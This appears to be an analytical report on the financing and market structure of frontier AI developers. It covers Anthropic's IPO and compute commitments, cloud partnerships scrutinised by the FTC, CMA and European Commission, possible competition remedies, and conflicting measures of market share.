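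Incumbents have supplied a good part of the money for both leading start-ups, Anthropic and OpenAI. By late 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google about $3 billion, while Microsoft had backed OpenAI with $13.75 billion and held 27% of it, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Anthropic often agreed to buy compute from a company at about the same time the company agreed to invest in it. In April 2026, for instance, Amazon promised to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

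By November 2026 Anthropic could raise money from the public on a similar scale. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 17 November set out a plan to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later Anthropic increased the offering to 980 million shares and priced them at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and about $79.4 billion of that went to Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available. Even in this public sale, an incumbent, Nvidia, was to buy $10 billion of the shares.

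The sale and the $146.6 billion in cash, investments and bank credit that Anthropic had at the end of September would together cover more than three years of payments at $70 billion a year. Few established companies could cover as much. The claim that only incumbents can pay is therefore wrong about Anthropic. A weaker version is still true, because Anthropic needed incumbents' money and credit for several years before the public would finance it, and by then it was one of the most valuable companies in the world.

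Hyperscalers can pay more easily because advertising, retail and cloud services bring in money whether or not their AI models succeed. But AI infrastructure takes up most of their operating profits, leaving less cash for shareholders and increasing their need to borrow. Even Google, the largest owner of AI chips, agreed to pay SpaceX about $30 billion for more compute, at $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029.

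OpenAI is supposed to share the cost of Stargate, its plan for $500 billion of AI infrastructure, with Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. Such partnerships bring in organisations that have capital but no leading model of their own, so the money for frontier AI doesn't have to come only from the companies developing it.

### Developers that gave up their independence

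Other start-ups found the cost too high, probably including Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai, which made licensing deals with hyperscalers in 2024. Adept gave the clearest financial reason, saying that continuing with its original plan would have required it to devote much of its attention to raising money for its models. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion only the year before, so it had not simply run out of cash. It may have judged that it couldn't attract enough customers to justify the next, much larger round.

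xAI is a less clear-cut case. It became part of SpaceX, which had rockets and satellites to sell and could raise $75 billion on the stock market. SpaceXAI still develops models, but its contracts to rent compute to Anthropic are worth up to $120.5 billion and should bring in about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A developer with a large stock of chips and too few customers can thus stay in the business by renting to a rival. Inflection and Adept had no comparable fleet of their own to fall back on.

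### Would a bust leave fewer developers?

Anthropic's contracts show how a fall in demand could become a financial crisis. Its revenue could drop within weeks, while most of its payments would stay the same. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that it could cancel the SpaceX contracts, but only from 2027 and with 90 days' notice. After that it would have to use its savings, borrow from Broadcom at a higher rate or sell shares at a lower price. A developer with similar contracts and less cash would have to borrow or sell shares sooner.

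Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. American railway history offers some support. Many railways went bankrupt after the financial panic of 1893, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised a number of them into larger systems. In AI, the likely buyers would be hyperscalers, which could pay with profits from other businesses. They already supply developers with compute, so they could also offer to forgive a failing developer's bills as part of the price.

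A bust can also help newcomers, because the assets remain usable after their owners fail. After the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, unused fibre-optic cable made it much cheaper to start an internet business. An AI bust would similarly leave lenders with chips that they had to sell or rent. New developers could get these chips at lower prices, while established ones kept paying the prices they had agreed in 2026. A developer with $895 billion of commitments would then be at a serious disadvantage.

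Chips lose value faster than railway track or cable, so the opportunity would be shorter. The rise in rents for four-year-old H100s suggests older chips can stay useful longer than many people expected, but those rents rose during a shortage, which a bust would end. Some chips would also be easier for a newcomer to use than others. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's TPUs are riskier to rent out again than Nvidia's chips because fewer developers use them. TPUs make up much of the hardware behind Anthropic's leases.

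Whether more developers could survive after the bust depends on what caused it. In the √(S/F) model, four developers survive when customers spend $100 billion and a competitive model costs $5 billion a year. If investors pull back but customers keep spending, cheaper chips might halve that cost, and six could survive. If customers also halve their spending, the number stays at four, and if spending falls further than costs, it drops below four. A collapse in investment is therefore better for long-run competition than a collapse in demand, though in either case some developers would fail before new ones arrived.

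The guarantors could get into trouble too. Broadcom could owe about $43 billion under the October guarantee and up to $29 billion under the earlier one, and it has promised to lend Anthropic another $42 billion. If it recovered nothing, it would lose $114 billion, about the revenue it expects from AI chips in its 2027 financial year. That is an extreme case, but Moody's has warned that Broadcom's risk would grow if it made several such deals in a short period. Semafor points to the insurers Ambac and MBIA, which guaranteed more than $1 trillion of debt before the 2008 financial crisis. When they lost their high credit ratings, every bond they had insured did too.

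A bust severe enough to hurt Broadcom would also make lenders doubt Broadcom's promises to other customers. Smaller data-centre companies that depend on Google's guarantees would have trouble borrowing if Google stopped offering them. Chips would then be cheap, but few lenders would be willing to fund new developers to rent them. The companies best placed to buy would be those with large profits from outside AI, which is the main reason to take Wheeler's warning seriously.

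## Do cloud companies and chipmakers control the developers they supply and fund?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not choose the directors of Anthropic or OpenAI, or decide what those developers build. But their contracts can affect how much compute a developer gets, when it can release a model and who may sell it. The cloud companies' influence weakened between 2023 and 2026 as both developers found other suppliers, but they still have some because chips are scarce.

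### Five roles at once

Google is Anthropic's supplier, reseller and competitor. It has also invested about $23 billion in the company and uses Claude. Anthropic's prospectus describes the cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

These roles give Google mixed motives. When a business chooses Gemini over Claude, Google gains a sale but may lose a resale fee, some chip rent and a little of the value of its Anthropic shares. Lee Hepner of the newsletter BIG has drawn attention to such ties, and a Russian account of his argument, *IPO Anthropic обнажило финансовую зависимость технологических гигантов друг от друга* (2026), adds that they could weaken price competition but do not prove that the companies avoid competing. The shareholding alone is probably too small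 to matter much, because with a stake of about 6.6%, Google would recover less than 7 cents of each dollar of profit that moved from Gemini to Claude.

The resale business gives the cloud companies more influence. Their customers brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. In the same six months, the fees Anthropic paid to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If all of that increase went to the three cloud companies, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar their customers spent on Claude, compared with about 16 cents in 2025. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic has other sales partners.

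The shares carry little formal power. Anthropic gives its strategic partners mainly non-voting shares. An independent trust elects most of the board, and a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Amazon has an economic stake of roughly 9% and could gain another 11% by converting its notes into shares. Its agreement with Anthropic limits it to 12%, but Amazon can waive that limit, so the use of non-voting shares is the stronger safeguard.

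### What did the FTC find in the contracts?

The best evidence on the terms comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to hand over information about the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The agency can demand such information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

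The study did not collect evidence from rival developers or cloud customers, and by its own description it is not a legal or economic analysis. It also blacks out many names and figures, so readers learn that "at least one" partnership contained a term, but often not which one.

Exclusivity was the clearest restriction. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, so OpenAI could not rent chips from Amazon or Google when it needed more. Another contract required a developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as current as those it sold directly, so it could not launch a model on its own service first or attract customers there with a better version.

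Developers also had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. Switching to another cloud was slow. OpenAI agreed to move its work to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Switching is harder because each type of chip needs its own software. Code written for Nvidia's CUDA platform doesn't run on Amazon's Trainium chips, which were available only in Amazon's cloud at the time of the study.

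The partnerships also gave cloud companies information about developers that compete with them. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue. Another planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Some companies placed engineers in each other's teams. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to continue the work itself.

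Consultation rights were weaker. At least one contract entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and the investor Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The study does not show that anyone used these positions to overrule a developer.

In return, the developers got substantial benefits, including technical help, access to business customers and discounts much larger than some that cloud companies advertised. Other developers may have lost out as a result. One cloud company wrote that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips at steep discounts, which encouraged hoarding. In 2023 a cloud company also admitted that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. A partnership can therefore harm competition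 even if both partners are happy with it.

Anthropic's prospectus raises several of the same concerns. The company's cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learn about its business to inform their competitive strategies, as Forlini reports. The filing also says that these suppliers can see some of Anthropic's prices and commercial terms.

There are signs that the first of these risks has become real. *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) links Anthropic's trouble getting enough capacity to the three cloud companies increasingly seeing it as a competitor. But all three were short of chips, and almost any supplier would have had trouble meeting such demand. Evidence that they treated Anthropic worse than a similar non-competing customer would be much more convincing.

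### When would a supplier shut out a rival?

Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models shows how foreclosure works. A company with its data in Amazon's cloud could not buy those models from Amazon, but it could make a separate agreement with OpenAI or move some of its work to Microsoft. Amazon lost the chance to offer one of the most popular AI products, and its customers gained a reason to switch to Microsoft. The foreclosure was only partial, because Amazon could offer Claude instead.

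A cloud company could also refuse to rent compute to a competing developer, but this can be expensive. Suppose Google earns $30 of profit on every $100 of compute it rents to Anthropic. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic turns that $100 of compute into about $170 of sales. If Google makes $40 of profit on every $100 of Gemini sales, it would have to win $75 of Anthropic's $170 in sales, or 44%, to replace the lost profit. OpenAI and others would be competing for those sales too.

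During a chip shortage, Google would lose almost nothing by turning Anthropic away, because it could rent the same chips to someone else or use them for Gemini. It could also avoid refusing openly by putting its own projects first and saying, perhaps truthfully, that it had no chips to spare. A regulator would find it hard to tell whether the shortage was the real reason.

### Have OpenAI and Anthropic become independent?

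OpenAI has moved far from its original arrangement with Microsoft, largely because it needed more compute than Microsoft could supply. It agreed to use Google's cloud in summer 2025. In February 2026 it chose Amazon as the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents, and planned to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in return. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

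In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI ended most of the remaining exclusivity between them, on terms set out in Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud, though they normally launch on Microsoft's first. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. The rate is reportedly 20%, which neither company has confirmed.

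Microsoft would also have a lot to lose by cutting off OpenAI. It received about $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of its total revenue, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Analysts cited in 东方财富网's *OpenAI或贡献微软过半AI收入* (2026) estimate that OpenAI provides more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue, perhaps nearly 70%.

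Anthropic avoided relying on one cloud company earlier. It has spent years building software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, depending on which suits the task. This strengthens its bargaining position when it needs new capacity. It has less freedom with the capacity it has already ordered, because most of those contracts are binding and, according to its prospectus, moving work elsewhere would be "costly" and "time-consuming".

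Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's total revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Nscale | about 2,300% |

Amazon could lose Anthropic's payments without much trouble, though it would lose money on its investment in Anthropic, which it valued at $238.7 billion in September 2026. Nscale, a young data-centre company, could hardly survive without those payments. By adding smaller suppliers like Nscale, Anthropic has found partners that are at least as dependent on the relationship as it is.

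Chipmakers fit the same pattern. Broadcom has lent to Anthropic and guaranteed its debts, so it would have influence if Anthropic ran short of money, but it also depends on Anthropic for a large part of its sales. Nvidia promised in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Nvidia earns far more from chips than from AI models, so it has less reason than Google to hold back a developer. Its influence comes mainly from deciding who gets chips first, and Anthropic can reduce that influence by using TPUs and Trainium.

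Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic would lease chips and data-centre space through its own partners, which would further reduce its dependence on cloud companies. It would control the daily use of the machines and would no longer compete with Google's own projects for space in Google's buildings. But it would still rely on Google's technology and credit, because many of the chips are Google's TPUs and Google guarantees the rent at several sites.

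### Is renting from a rival competition or dependence?

Anthropic rents Colossus 1 from SpaceX, the parent of its rival SpaceXAI, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to a CNBC report cited by Your AI Reference (2026).

The deal shows that the market for compute works even between rivals. SpaceX could have kept its spare chips idle to hold Anthropic back, but it chose to rent them out. Anthropic also gained an alternative to the three cloud companies, which should help it in negotiations with them.

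The cancellation terms make it a risky alternative, however. Colossus 1 equals nearly a quarter of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. If Grok became more popular, SpaceX might want it back, and Anthropic would have three months to replace it in a market where new capacity often takes longer to arrive. Anthropic could manage if chips were plentiful, so the contract mostly creates competition during a surplus but mostly creates dependence during a shortage. In December 2026, it was closer to dependence, although SpaceX would struggle to replace a customer that brings in so much of its revenue.

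### Does the money go round in a circle?

Critics of these partnerships argue that the cloud companies are paying themselves. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, describes a cycle in which a cloud company invests in a developer, the developer spends the money on that company's cloud, and the company reports the spending as revenue. The growing compute bill makes the developer look like a serious contender and helps justify a higher valuation in the next funding round, which raises the value of the cloud company's stake. Because the cloud company also sells the compute, it has less reason than an ordinary investor to press the developer to keep that bill low.

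The FTC found some support for this. Internal documents suggest that several companies saw the investments and compute contracts as linked, although one cloud company had said publicly that different teams handled them. One company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. A cloud company also noted that it risked little, since it could resell the compute or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

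A comparison of the sums shows how the circle has changed:

| Partnership with Anthropic | Investment, $ billion | Cloud spending promised in return, $ billion | Investment as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, September 2023 | up to 4 | 4 | up to 100% |
| Google, 2023 | 2.55 | at least 3 | up to 85% |
| Amazon, October 2026 | up to 33 | at least 110 | up to 30% |
| Google, October 2026 | up to 43 | at least 114.5 | up to 38% |
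| Microsoft, October 2026 | up to 5 | at least 44.9 | up to 11% |

The investments for 2026 include everything each company had paid or promised since 2023. In 2023, nearly all the money could have come back to the investor. By 2026, at least 60% of the payments to each cloud company had to come from sources other than its own investment. Some could come from other investors, but customers now pay a large part, since Anthropic's revenue exceeds its compute bill. Some of that revenue came from Amazon, Google and Microsoft paying to use Claude, though the prospectus figures cited here don't show how much.

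Defenders reply that this is ordinary supplier finance, like Nvidia's support for CoreWeave. Aircraft and telecoms equipment makers have long offered it, and both sides get something of value. Anthropic, for example, receives compute it can use to serve paying customers. The practice becomes dangerous when the supplier's sales depend on customers who could not buy without its help. Lucent, an American telephone equipment maker, lent heavily to new telecoms companies in the late 1990s, then lost both the loans and the sales when many of them failed.

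Grogan also doubts the valuations, because Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic using its own assumptions. This objection is weaker now that outside investors have paid more than Amazon's estimate. In September 2026 Amazon valued its convertible notes at about $79.44 for each share it could claim, compared with $70.91 in Anthropic's own accounts. Outside investors then paid $83 a share when Anthropic went public in November, though all three figures might have been too optimistic.

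The more serious remaining problem is that the same shock would hit all of these companies at once. If demand for AI fell sharply, Microsoft could lose OpenAI's payments, the $7.2 billion OpenAI already owed it in September 2026, and much of the value of its 27% stake. Hepner argues that such links can spread one company's trouble to the whole industry. That is a reason to worry about financial stability even if the partnerships don't harm competition.

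### What have the authorities done?

The FTC's staff report imposed no duties. FTC chair Lina Khan said in a statement released by the agency that the partnerships could create lock-in and deprive start-ups of important inputs. But two commissioners partly dissented (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*), and Andrew Ferguson replaced Khan as chair three days later. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its partnerships have drawn antitrust scrutiny and could draw more.

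Britain's Competition and Markets Authority came closest to answering whether a cloud company controls a developer. UK merger law distinguishes material influence over a company's policy from control of the company. In March 2025 the authority decided that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but had not gained control. It therefore could not review the partnership as a new merger, though it stressed that this did not mean the partnership was good for competition. It had already closed its reviews of Anthropic's partnerships, after finding that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic and that Amazon's deal was too small for UK merger rules.

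The UK authority also examined the cloud market, and in July 2025 its inquiry group concluded that competition was not working well, partly because customers found it hard to switch providers. The group recommended that the authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft.

The European Union has gone further with its Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services were gatekeepers, as SCL's *European Commission says Amazon and Microsoft cloud services may fall within the* (2026) explains. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that they were, although neither met the law's numerical thresholds, according to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's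 market leading cloud services* (2026).

The Commission had not announced a final decision by early December 2026. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reports that the Commission expected to decide within weeks and would add new duties to the existing ones. Amazon and Microsoft would then have six months to comply, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*, so developers are unlikely to benefit before mid-2027. Slaughter and May notes that a separate investigation is examining whether the law's duties suit cloud services.

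### Would the proposed remedies help developers?

Gatekeeper rules would limit some of the cloud companies' advantages by restricting Amazon and Microsoft from favouring their own products and requiring them to make it easier for customers to move data and combine services. The law also bars gatekeepers from using business customers' private data to compete with them, which would address one of the FTC staff's main concerns. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, proposes applying these duties as a principle of "cloud neutrality" and banning companies from tying cloud services to their own login and access systems.

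ICLE's *Clouded Judgment*, a brief from a US law and economics group, objects that the Commission confuses being large with being a gatekeeper. The law requires the Commission to show that businesses depend on these clouds to reach customers and that the companies' position is entrenched. Amazon says that European cloud customers have plenty of choice and that the EU's Data Act already covers interoperability. Amazon and Microsoft have about 55% of the European market, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, but that share doesn't settle whether they are gatekeepers. OpenAI's slow move to Microsoft's cloud is better evidence of entrenchment, though it concerns only one unusually demanding customer.

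Even a successful designation would leave two gaps. First, the Commission has not proposed to include Google's cloud, although Anthropic's largest minimum commitment is to Google. Microsoft complains that leaving Google out ignores its growing power, and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants a separate investigation of Google. Second, the duties focus on fair treatment and switching, and do not clearly require a cloud company to give a rival developer chips that the cloud company wants for itself.

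A stronger remedy would separate the businesses. Narechania and Sitaraman argue for rules that stop companies from competing with the customers that depend on their infrastructure. A cloud company that could not sell its own models would have no reason to favour them over Claude. But Google has improved its chips by developing models alongside them, and separation could end that. If the rules also banned investments in developers, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose an important source of funding. Both could probably replace it now, but a new developer might find that much harder.

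Authorities could instead prohibit exclusive contracts and let the investments continue. OpenAI's experience suggests that a leading developer can do without exclusivity once it has other suppliers. But exclusivity may persuade a company to pay for a risky project. In 2020 Microsoft built one of the world's five most powerful publicly known supercomputers exclusively for OpenAI, more than two years before ChatGPT's success made clear how much money such a machine could earn. A time limit on exclusivity might preserve some of that incentive without locking a developer in for a decade.

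Governments could also subsidise compute. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) modelled a market in which two firms pay a developer to adapt its model to their needs, then sell the results to consumers. Subsidies helped consumers only when the costs of compute and data preparation were already low. Rules that increased price competition helped only when those costs were high, because lower prices also gave firms less reason to pay for a better model. Rules that made firms compete on quality always helped consumers but reduced the firms' profits.

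The model leaves out cloud companies' shareholdings and chip shortages, so it can't show whether a subsidy would weaken Google's influence over Anthropic. In a shortage, a subsidy could even strengthen that influence. If a government gives start-ups money for compute but the supply of chips stays the same, they can bid more for the same machines, and part of the subsidy goes to the cloud companies through higher rents.

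## Do compute and institutional strength bring control of the market for AI models?

No developer controlled the market for AI models in late 2026. Anthropic had the highest revenue, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind were using more compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had far more users than Anthropic. Google and Meta own more chips than OpenAI or Anthropic but have sold fewer models to businesses. Most of these companies seem to have secured a place among the leaders through their large resources, but those resources don't seem to have determined which company came first.

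### Who leads depends on the measure

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Users, late 2025 | about 20 million | about 800 million |
| Paid US consumer accounts, March 2026 | one for every five at OpenAI | five for every one at Anthropic |
| US businesses paying, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Anthropic published its revenue in a filing. OpenAI gave its revenue figure to investors on a private call, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The user numbers come from Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025). OpenAI has since reported 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

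OpenAI's lead in users brings in less money than its size suggests, because few people pay. Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* reports that, in card data on 82 million American consumers, only 2.9% paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI in April 2026. The New Consumer's *Claude is getting consumers to spend* adds that Claude's subscribers spend far more per person than ChatGPT's.

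The leader changes again when usage is measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Vercel is a platform that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. In August 2026, open-weight models processed more than half of the tokens on Vercel, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic's tokens must therefore have cost, on average, at least roughly twice as much as those from open-weight models.

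The business figures come from Ramp, which provides payment cards to companies. Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts any payment in a month, so a $20 subscription counts as much as a $1 million bill (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that the median business spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was $10,200. That top 1% accounts for 80% of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, so a developer could have the most customers and still be far behind in sales.

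### Two investors name different leaders

Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI. In the winter of 2025–26, each firm published a survey of corporate spending in which the company it had invested in came first. Menlo's annual report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), gave Anthropic 40% of the market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Andreessen Horowitz's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) gave OpenAI about 56%.

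| | Menlo Ventures | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 495 decision-makers in the United States | 100 senior executives in several regions |
| Companies | Large companies and start-ups | Revenue of at least $500 million, no AI coding start-ups |
| What the share measures | Spending through APIs, estimated from workloads | Each company's own report of its spending on models |

Menlo's figures cover APIs, the connections through which companies' own software sends requests to models, so they leave out ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions. They include start-ups that sell coding tools, which often buy a lot from Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz excluded those start-ups and acknowledges that it did not choose its respondents at random.

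The difference in samples can't easily explain the whole gap. If OpenAI had 56% of spending by large companies but only 27% of all spending, large companies could account for at most 48% of all spending (27 ÷ 56), even if nobody else bought anything from OpenAI. If OpenAI had 20% of the remaining spending, large companies would account for only about a fifth of the total. Yet Wang and colleagues surveyed large companies because those companies have most of the money for information technology.

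Anthropic's accounts don't match Menlo's estimates. Tully and colleagues at Menlo estimated that companies spent $12.5 billion on model APIs in 2025, so a 40% share would be $5 billion. But Reuters found that customers who paid by usage brought Anthropic only about $3.8 billion that year, or 30% of Menlo's estimated total. Menlo must have overestimated the market, Anthropic's share or both.

Respondents to the other survey expected OpenAI to get 53% of their spending in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. By the third quarter, Anthropic was earning 1.7 times as much as OpenAI, even with all ChatGPT subscriptions included in OpenAI's total. The forecast could still be right for very large companies, but it was badly wrong for the market as a whole.

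### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

By Menlo's count, OpenAI's share of the corporate market fell from 50% in 2023 to 34% a year later, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 24%. This was partly because some companies had moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the Menlo report quoted by Willison (2024). Anthropic was strongest in programming, with an estimated 54% of the market for coding models in late 2025, against 21% for OpenAI. Businesses also spent more on AI for coding than for any other use. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026.

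Anthropic took longer to overtake OpenAI in total revenue. In 2025 OpenAI earned nearly three times as much, according to PYMNTS (2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026, while OpenAI's passed $40 billion (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). In April 2026, Anthropic also passed OpenAI in the number of businesses paying it through Ramp.

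The race has since become closer. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter and Anthropic's by 47%, a sharp slowdown from the second quarter. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to disappointing Claude models while OpenAI's Astra impressed users.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not directly comparable. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the cloud company's share as an expense. OpenAI counted only its own 20% share when Microsoft's cloud sold its models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*.

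Anthropic still leads OpenAI after a rough correction for cloud companies' fees. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue comes through these companies. If they kept 16% to 35% of that revenue, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue after fees was $14.1 to $15.7 billion. If Anthropic had counted only 20% of its cloud sales as revenue, as OpenAI did, its total would have been about $10.4 billion, roughly level with OpenAI's. That total understates Anthropic's income, because it keeps far more than 20% of those sales, but it shows how much of the gap could come from accounting.

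Total customer spending on each company's models is harder to compare, because OpenAI does not publish Microsoft's sales of its models. On the same 20% terms, Microsoft would have had to sell about $8.7 billion of OpenAI's models in the quarter for total spending on them to match spending on Anthropic's.

Based on compute at the end of 2025, OpenAI should have come first and Anthropic third. Anthropic has added much more compute since then, but much of it seems to have followed demand. In the third quarter of 2026 it used $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost more than capacity reserved for years, according to Financial Express (2026). If Anthropic had built its lead by stockpiling chips, it would have had less need to pay extra for capacity at short notice. Compute and revenue still reinforce each other, as You and Bye point out, but in Anthropic's case a popular product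 seems to have started the cycle.

### Why didn't Google and Meta come first?

Google and Meta use many of their chips for their other businesses, but their AI teams still had amounts of compute comparable to Anthropic's.

Google's main problem with corporate customers was coding, the most valuable part of the market. Wang and colleagues found Gemini strong across a wide range of uses except software development. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it led most of the major tests but trailed Claude on a well-known test of fixing real software faults. Anthropic widened that gap with a new model a week later.

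Menlo estimates that Google tripled its share of the corporate market from 7% in 2023 to 21% in 2025. Google also benefits from AI beyond its model sales. If Gemini makes search more useful or attracts customers to Google's cloud, the income appears in those businesses.

Meta instead let others download its Llama models, so companies could run them without paying Meta for each answer. But Llama fell behind even when measured by use. Meta released no major new version between April 2025 and the end of the year, and open-weight models' share of the corporate market dropped from 19% to 11%. Compute would have allowed Meta to train a successor sooner, but could not guarantee a good one.

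### What does institutional strength add?

Besides compute, established companies have the advantage of institutional strength, meaning distribution (the channels through which a company reaches customers), existing customers, brand, cash reserves, legal capacity and political access.

Distribution and existing customers have helped Microsoft most. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 94% of large companies had adopted Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software, and 74% had adopted GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. The survey also found that 65% of companies preferred an established supplier's product when a suitable one was available, because they trusted the supplier and could connect the product to their existing systems more easily. Microsoft achieved this adoption largely with OpenAI's models, so a company can control access to customers without having the best model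 itself.

But a licence doesn't show that employees like or use a product. In an earlier Andreessen Horowitz survey, software developers' willingness to recommend Microsoft's Copilot fell by 48 points after they had tried Cursor, a coding tool from a start-up. Tully and colleagues explain that Cursor released features faster and let users switch to the newest Claude model on the day it came out. They estimate that start-ups received 63% of corporate spending on AI applications in 2025, up from 36% the year before, but this excludes AI features built into existing software, where established companies are strongest.

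Google can offer Gemini to people who already use its search engine, email and phones. It had these channels throughout ChatGPT's rise, but OpenAI still became the leader. OpenAI declared a "code red" only after Google released Gemini 3, pausing work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents to improve ChatGPT. The timing suggests that distribution helps a company much more once it also has a model that people want.

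A start-up can also pay its rivals to distribute its models. Anthropic tells investors that the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft give it a reach that a single company could hardly build alone. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) reports that Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs rose from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because of fees to sales partners. The 2026 figure was about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Without the clouds, Anthropic would have avoided most of these costs but probably lost many sales.

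OpenAI's brand has helped it more with consumers than with businesses. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users between late 2025 and late 2026, but the share of businesses on Ramp that paid OpenAI was the same in October 2026 as a year earlier. Many of OpenAI's corporate customers stayed with older models that worked well enough. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 46% of its corporate customers were using its newest models, while 75% of Anthropic's customers were using Anthropic's latest versions. OpenAI's early start therefore helped it keep customers, but those customers had little reason to spend more.

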